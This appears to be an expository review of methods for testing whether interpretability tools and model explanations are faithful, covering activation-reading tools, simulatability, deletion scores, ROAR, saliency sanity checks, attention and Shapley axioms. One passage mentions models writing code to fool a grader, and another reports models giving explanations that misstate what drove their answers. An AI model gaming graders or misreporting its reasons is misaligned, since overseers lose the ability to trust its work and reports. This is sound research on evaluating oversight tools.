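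The test measures whether interpretability tools help a reader estimate the probability that a claim is true. The reader, usually Claude Opus 4.8, is given the conversation and the claim. In some conditions it can also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them in English, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in English, and a sparse autoencoder lists the learned features that are active.

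None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for readers from three companies. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues also varied how often the reader could consult a tool and how much text it returned. The largest improvement was 0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

The tools sometimes helped. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the cause of the mistake. In other cases the output misled the reader, and the two effects cancelled out. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the reader could already see those in the conversation. The reader needed the causal link between them, and the natural-language autoencoder's output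 contained an explicit one for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

All three tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and an investigator tried to find it. A secret word can show up in the activations without appearing in the conversation, so an investigator can find it by looking for out-of-place concepts. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is often already in the prompt.

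Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits on the result. Anyone able to run the model could find the answers by making the edits, whereas interpretability tools are most useful when no such experiment is possible. The test also excludes methods that change activations, because they would come close to running the experiment. Current tools may miss relevant information in the activations, or that information may be recoverable only from the weights. Some of the claims may be impossible to predict by any method, so the highest achievable score is unknown. In a blog post about the paper, they add that most of the behaviours are fairly simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for a tool to find.

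### Whether models can explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable result for the explanations that models write themselves. They compared a reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the normalized gain is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A negative value means the explanation misled the reader.

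The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why, and the reader predicts its decision about a patient who differs in at most two details, such as age. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. But in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five reader models to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car that was about to kill four men when swerving would have killed four women instead. It explained that it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were exchanged.

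Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no such evidence. They trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. When they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

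These results do not strictly contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations models ordinarily write, on cases where a reader who is told which details mattered for one patient can apply that directly to the next. CHIVE deliberately selects surprising behaviour, and its test of privileged access compares trained yes-or-no predictions, not explanations. The strength of the reader may also matter. Hong and Roth found that the average gain from explanations fell from about 30 points to 15 when they replaced a weak judge model with a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

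A reader can also benefit from an explanation without learning anything specific to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a judge the reasoning that Llama had written about a passage. This improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers to another question about the passage by 24.0 points, and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The latter gain was not far below the 18.4 and 22.3 points gained from those models' own reasoning, so most of what the judge learned was evidently about the passage. Mayne and colleagues' study guards against this by comparing self-explanations with outside explanations, which makes the remaining advantage for self-explanations harder to dismiss.

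### Readers that bypass the explanation

A language model may be a poor substitute for a human reader if it can already do the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested language models as readers on classifiers that sort texts into categories, such as biographies into "surgeon" or "dentist". As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a reader who always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. Readers given only the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, which required matching at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Presumably the readers and the classifier misclassify the same ambiguous texts.

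Adding explanations made little difference to readers' scores. For the three biography categories of dentist, physician and surgeon, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used "professor" and "faculty", but readers scored 71.2 per cent with either. Explicitly telling readers to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0", an obvious remedy, lets an explanation score well just by revealing what each label means, because readers have to learn this from the explanations. The researchers tested this with an invented explanation that only names the category, such as "surgeon" when the classifier outputs "Class 0". It doesn't describe how the classifier decides, yet it outscored every real method of the same type. Removing the category name from the explanation would not be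 enough, since a synonym would reveal the same information.

The readers in these experiments were fairly small and wrote no reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. The problem also affects some tests more than others. Hase and Potts excluded generic questions that the simulator could get right by answering them itself, and CHIVE compares each tool with a reader that has only the conversation. Chen and colleagues' precision measure has no comparison of this kind, so a high score on it is harder to interpret.

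### What automation changed

Counterfactual simulatability clearly guided the design of a method. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers could train models directly on the simulatability score, and Hase and Potts did so in 2026, using a reward that applies the definition to one altered input. CHIVE also led to a training method. Models trained to predict the effects of its prompt edits became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training did not target hints.

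The definition has been less successful at settling disagreements. Researchers can now compare results directly, and Karvonen and colleagues reused some of Hase and Potts's cues. But each group still chooses its own altered inputs and readers, and the definition does not determine which choice is right. The dispute over hints continues for a similar reason. People can agree on how often a chain of thought omits a hint but still disagree about whether an omission is unfaithful.

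The tests have exposed many misleading explanations and weaknesses in the scoring itself, but so far they have had only a modest effect on the use of interpretability tools. Anthropic often evaluates new models with tools like the three that failed CHIVE's test. Karvonen and colleagues still consider such tools valuable as evidence about internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive and checking them by experiment where possible.

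## Faithfulness scores for highlighted inputs

Prediction tests need a reader, and readers also draw on what they already know. Researchers who study feature attribution often test methods without readers. If a method highlights certain words as the reason for a model's output, they delete those words, run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg called for graded measures of faithfulness in 2020. At the time, researchers mostly judged a method as either faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg compared a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn, and they wanted a formal definition under which a method could be faithful enough for some purpose. A method might be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering, or on some inputs but not others. They left the definition to future work.

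They also identified three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations of two models that behave alike.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanation changes when the input and output barely do.
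- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Heatmaps can then be faithful, and deletion is a fair way to test them.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. The school method of addition and the method that Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude give the same sums through different steps, which contradicts the model assumption. The linearity assumption fails whenever one word's effect depends on another, as in "not good". Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the linearity assumption, but deletion scores are hard to interpret without it.

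### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known deletion scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its chosen output on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

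sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a review is negative. Its confidence falls to 40 per cent without the highlighted words and to 85 per cent with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

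The scores can conflict when words do not contribute independently. For example, a model might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 if a review contains "dreadful" or "tedious", and 0.50 otherwise. Suppose a method highlights only "dreadful" in a review that contains both words. Deleting "dreadful" leaves the probability at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the word looks irrelevant. Keeping only "dreadful" also leaves it at 0.90, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. If the model instead gave 0.90 only when both words were present, each score would be 0.40, and the same highlight would do well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency.

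Many methods give every word a number for its importance instead of picking out a few words. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues calculated the faithfulness scores using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, then averaged them. The table shows their results for film reviews. The gradient method bases a word's importance on how much the model's output changes when the numbers representing that word change slightly.

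| Ranking of words | Agreement with people's highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked, which is a measure of plausibility. Deleting the words LIME picked lowered the model's confidence more, which is a measure of faithfulness. LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness test because it builds its explanation by perturbing the text and recording how the model's output changes, which is close to what the scores measure. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises the general worry that such metrics mainly measure how much an explanation method resembles the metric.

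Sufficiency has also guided the design of methods. In one approach from 2016, a first network selects words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard the selected words as faithful by construction, although the first network's reasons for choosing them remain hidden. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trained networks to report a small part of the input that is enough for their prediction. Whether a part is enough depends on what replaces the rest of the input, so the researchers trained and tested under several versions of the definition. They accept that no single version captures a model's internal behaviour.

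### Deleted inputs and retraining

A text with half its words missing, or a photograph with most of its pixels painted over, is unlike the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the strangeness of the input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Their image classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

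Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds in this correction:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger drop means a better ranking.

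Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, on three image datasets. They tested gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values while computing the gradient). None of the three did better than a random ranking of the pixels or an edge detector, which finds sharp changes of brightness without using the network. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

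To check ROAR against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, putting the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they reached the four informative ones.

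This favours ROAR only under one meaning of importance. All 16 features share a common disturbance, and a linear model fitted to them will use the twelve "useless" features to subtract that disturbance from the other four, just as age is used to correct a blood-pressure reading in Haufe and colleagues' example. Removing those features therefore damages the original model's calculation. Deletion without retraining detects that dependence, whereas ROAR measures whether a new model could perform well without those features.

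*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also argues that the retrained network is a surrogate, so a result about it may not hold for the original. For example, the classifier in Colin and colleagues' study told huskies from wolves by the background, so a correct heatmap would highlight the background. If ROAR removed the background, a new network could learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy might then hardly drop, and the correct heatmap would get a poor score.

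Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method's ROAR score can also improve when its attribution maps lose information. They blurred the maps without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing operation did so in 74. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area, since neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered deletions but not for the loss of a whole object. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71 per cent accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28 per cent.

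Song and colleagues show the flaw more exactly with a two-pixel example. Suppose the label always equals the first pixel. A map that tracks differences between models will sometimes highlight the second pixel, and deleting that pixel leaves the label readable from the first. A map that highlights the first pixel for every model gets a better score, because deleting that pixel always makes the label unreadable, even though the map contains no information about the model.

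*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes two proposed repairs. ROAD targets problems with replacing every deleted pixel by a fixed value, and EVAL-X scores methods with a single network trained on randomly masked images. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for strange inputs, but notes that retraining takes so much computation that ROAR has been used only in small experiments.

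### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps (heatmaps of images) without deleting any of the input. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that knowledge. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back in 17 stages, and recomputed the map after each stage. They also trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, then compared the maps. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

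Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed even after all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A person who saw the crisp outline of a bird could easily take it as evidence that the network had recognised the bird, when the outline came mostly from the photograph.

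In the integrated gradients map, the bird was still visible after scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the scores' signs had changed, so the correlation fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs. The test's procedure is exact, but whether some methods pass depends on which similarity measure the researcher picks.

Passing the tests proves little, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, since different weights would produce different noise. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and hoped that researchers would use them when designing new methods.

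Many papers have used sanity checks that test whether a saliency map depends on the model's weights. *SUNY* (2023) reports that its new method passes the check, which it treats as a test of whether an explanation is reliable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the same procedure on its own maps, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the image experiments and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, consistent with the original results. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the tests among the standard ways to evaluate a method and warns that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's parameters.

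The main criticism of these checks is that the outcome depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both it and plain gradients passed, and the researchers saw no reason in the checks to prefer either method. Ordinary photographs often have a single main object, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both outline it. Guided Backprop's earlier failure therefore shows that its maps can be nearly independent of the network, not that they always are.

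ROAR results also conflict with those of the weight test. Plain gradients passed the weight test but did no better than random on ROAR. On photographs of birds, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop scored best on ROAR, even though Guided Backprop had failed the weight test.

Even so, this is probably the clearest case of an exact criterion exposing a bad method. The test singled out particular methods, the comparison with edge detection made the failure easy to understand, and researchers began to check new methods the same way. Guided Backprop lost its standing, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) still included it as a comparison three years later. It also did badly there on ROAR, because removing the 70 per cent of pixels it ranked highest did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy. Researchers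 may keep a discredited method in their comparisons because it is familiar or easy to beat, so its inclusion does not mean anyone trusted its explanations.

### Whether attention is explanation

The dispute over attention began with a common way of reading language models. In the models concerned, an encoder turns each word t into a list of numbers h(t). The attention mechanism gives each word a weight a(t), with the weights adding up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted average

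a(1)h(1) + a(2)h(2) + … + a(T)h(T).

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gave two arguments against reading a large attention weight as a sign that the word was responsible for the output.

One of Jain and Wallace's premises was that attention weights, if they explain a prediction, should agree with other measures of which words matter. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. On film reviews, the correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the same ranking. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. They suspected the correlation was lower in the first model because its encoder read the whole text in both directions, so the numbers for one word could carry information from all the others.

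In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found these experiments convincing. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not the ground truth and that nobody can say objectively how strong the correlation should be.

An argument about alternative weights caused the dispute. Jain and Wallace held that if attention explains a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction, but often they didn't. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the output unchanged. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one would mislead.

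Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, and that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so the experiment did not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

So Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one. Their adversary learned to imitate the original model's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible:

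loss = difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. They succeeded, though the attention usually could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. On film reviews, an adversary matched the original model's accuracy with attention that differed by 0.405 on average, on a scale that runs to about 0.69. On another dataset, of short sentences from reviews, they could change the attention almost at will.

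"Attention is not not Explanation" compares the original models with versions that give every word equal weight. On two news datasets, the equal-weight version did almost as well, so finding alternative attention weights there proves nothing about attention in models that need it.

Their last experiment imposed fixed attention weights on a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The original weights evidently highlight words useful for the task, but this does not show that the original model relied on those words, which was the point in dispute.

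The two sides ended up agreeing on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial attention exists and warned researchers against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". After an online exchange with them, Jain and Wallace revised their paper to acknowledge that a trained attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They still thought that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations when there are several.

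The two sides still disagree about whether a faithful explanation has to be unique. No experiment can settle this, and they shared no formal definition that could. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer to the original question depends on what one means by explanation. They accepted that requiring uniqueness makes sense if the aim is to understand how the whole model connects inputs to outputs, but not if a plausible rationale is enough. Trying to define explanation therefore showed that the two sides meant different things by it, but did not require either to change its meaning.

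ERASER, which Jain and Wallace co-wrote, reported a graded result that fits neither slogan well. Attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, but was slightly better than random on six.

The dispute did make researchers more careful. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarised both papers and urged extreme caution in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models use words they have been told to avoid. It still measures attention, but states that the weights show how a model routes information and do not directly indicate what it uses. The study found nearly identical attention patterns whether the model avoided the forbidden word or used it.

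### How far the scores agree

ERASER's results suggest that faithfulness scores often disagree about which explanations are better, though they should usually agree if they all measure faithfulness. Gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention scores better on sufficiency in five of them. Most of those differences in sufficiency are small, but a researcher who reported only one score could honestly conclude that either method is better, depending on the score.

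More recent work describes the same problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares the two ERASER scores with infidelity, which measures how well the attribution scores predict changes in the model's output. The three scores can rank the same pair of explanations differently. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) responds to such disagreement by reporting four scores, including "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The soft versions partly mask each word in proportion to its importance, which makes the change to the input less abrupt.

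Adding scores does not show which one is right, so some researchers test the metrics themselves on cases where they know the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a quantity called diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the metric scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one

Suppose a model correctly denies that Rihanna is a researcher because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. A good metric should then score an explanation that mentions her singing above one that mentions how many albums she has sold. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers edit the model so that they know which explanation is faithful. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests whether the two ERASER scores can detect unfaithful highlights in the opposite case, where the model should have learned no connection between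 particular words and the answer. Its researchers expected this to be difficult.

Planted answers test a metric only for the kind of importance the researcher planted. Hooker and colleagues, for example, labelled 12 of their 16 features uninformative, although those 12 would be useful to a linear model.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics and hoped that their benchmark would prompt research into better ones. Some later users have been less cautious. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) says its metrics, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are widely recognised as reliable, and *CID* (2025) uses the two scores to argue that its new attribution method outperforms others on medical data. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness,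 five times the share that formally defined any objective. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 35 per cent had used quantitative metrics and 38 per cent some form of sanity check, while nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

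## Axioms for dividing credit among inputs

Researchers use deletion tests to evaluate existing attribution methods. They can also start with the conditions that a fair division of credit should meet, then look for a method that meets them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered inputs. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, are based on such axioms.

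### Integrated gradients

Let F be a model, x the input to explain and x′ a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. An attribution method must give each feature i a score a(i) for its part in moving the output from F(x′) to F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues began with two axioms. One is the first half of the sensitivity axiom that Haufe and colleagues discuss, which requires a non-zero score for any feature that changes the output on its own. The other, implementation invariance, requires the scores for F and another model G to be the same if F(z) = G(z) for every input z.

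Most existing methods violated one of the two axioms. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the plain gradient method gives the only feature no credit and fails sensitivity. Guided Backprop fails it for a similar reason. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, violate the other axiom because they can give the same feature different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

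Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms:

a(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The method multiplies this average by how far the feature has moved from its baseline value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(x) − F(x′). Computing them takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

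Here the axioms clearly guided the design of a method. A drawback of implementation invariance is that the scores cannot show which procedure a network uses, because the axiom, like Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, concerns only inputs and outputs.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine the players joining one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the total when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If there are n players and v(S) is what a group S earns without the others, then

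φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Researchers were using this formula to explain models by 2001, with features as the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it far more popular with SHAP. They pointed out that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a starting value φ(0) plus an amount φ(i) for each feature present. They then proposed three properties, in which f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present:

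- Local accuracy: the starting value and the amounts add up to the model's output, so f(x) = φ(0) + φ(1) + … + φ(n).
- Missingness: if feature i is absent from the input, φ(i) = 0.
- Consistency: if f′(S) − f′(S without i) ≥ f(S) − f(S without i) for every S, then feature i's score for model f′ is at least as high as its score for model f.

Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that other methods can have them too. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and absent features count as 0. A method that always adds the features in the same order gives all the credit to the last one. This method has the three properties, but it differs from Shapley values, which give each feature ⅓. The theorem needs a further condition, symmetry, which gives equal credit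 to features with interchangeable roles. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version that includes a symmetry condition.

The theorem also led directly to an algorithm. When LIME fits its linear model, it gives each altered input a weight chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the same procedure return Shapley values. For an altered input that keeps k of the M features, the weight is

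(M − 1) ÷ [ (number of ways to choose k of M) × k × (M − k) ]

They called the result Kernel SHAP, and showed that LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

### One function, several answers

Suppose a loan model approves an applicant (output 1) only if they have both a steady income, x₁ = 1, and a clean credit record, x₂ = 1. This is the AND function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. To explain an approval with Shapley values, we must decide what the model outputs when a feature is "missing". One option is to give missing features the values of a baseline applicant who has neither. If income is added first, the output stays at 0 because the record is still missing. If it is added second, the output rises from 0 to 1. Income's credit is the average of these two changes, ½, and by symmetry the record also gets ½.

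The table shows the results of other choices. In the last two rows, v(S) is the average output over applicants who share the features in S.

| Treatment of missing features | v(none) | v(income) | v(record) | v(both) | Income's score | Record's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline applicant has neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Baseline applicant has income only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
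| Average, all four combinations equally common | ¼ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| Average, half of applicants have both and half neither | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Every row is the unique solution to the Shapley axioms for its own v. The axioms don't determine v, which someone must choose before the theorem applies. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one of them. Integrated gradients has the same freedom and gives the same answers as the first two rows. With an all-black baseline, it gives every black pixel a score of zero, because x(i) − x′(i) = 0, even if the model is recognising a black cat.

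Being able to choose the baseline can be useful. For example, a person who was refused a loan cannot change their age, so a baseline with the same age keeps age out of the explanation and focuses it on things they can change. But often there is no obvious baseline.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with averages like those in the last two rows, which can give credit to features the model ignores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model computes y² and never uses x. In the data, x and y are both 5 in rare cases, and otherwise x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the input (5, 5) is 25. SHAP splits the difference of 22.5 equally between x and y, because learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5 too. In a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten measurements, the other seven also got non-zero scores. An auditor could conclude from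 such scores that a model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't. "Importance" is ambiguous here in the same way as in Haufe and colleagues' blood-pressure example.

Sundararajan and Najmi proved uniqueness results for two rival methods. Both results use the same four axioms, including linearity and symmetry, and add a fifth. Adding demand monotonicity singles out Shapley values with a fixed baseline. This axiom requires that when the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its score. Adding proportionality instead singles out integrated gradients. This axiom requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with the input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while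 the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit very differently. If the model returns the smaller of two numbers and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan called a preference between these "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives more sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but someone who prefers the Shapley answer can reject one axiom from each set.

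Shapley scores also depend on which model output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that switching between a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision could change the signs of the scores and even which feature ranked first.

### How practitioners choose

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but did not mind if the scores differed, since the methods use different scales.

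Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures such as feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which also requires those features to be in the same positions. They compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

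Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how steeply the model's output changes near the input, and the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the output.

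In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. One participant preferred integrated gradients to SmoothGrad as "more rigorous", citing its axioms. The axioms influenced people's choices by giving a method a good reputation rather than by showing that its explanation of a particular prediction was right. Of 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two used a metric.

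*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to disagreement between explanation methods by training models on which the methods agree. This makes disagreement less of a practical problem, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using attribution scores to predict how a model responds to changes in its inputs can be no better than guessing. People often use the scores this way. If income has a positive score, an applicant may expect a higher income to help. If a watermark on an X-ray has a score of zero, a doctor may assume that changing it would make no difference. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

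Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Even in a model with one feature, a score that satisfies completeness can fail to show how changing the feature would change the output. Suppose an applicant's income is 50, the baseline income is 0, and two models both output 0.3 at 0 and 0.5 at 50. Completeness requires income to get a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both. But the first model's output may still be rising at 50 while the second's is falling, so a higher income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. If the first model's output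 at 0 were 0.7 instead, with no change near 50, the score would be −0.2, although the right advice to the applicant would be the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it fixes the score of a feature that acts separately from the rest.

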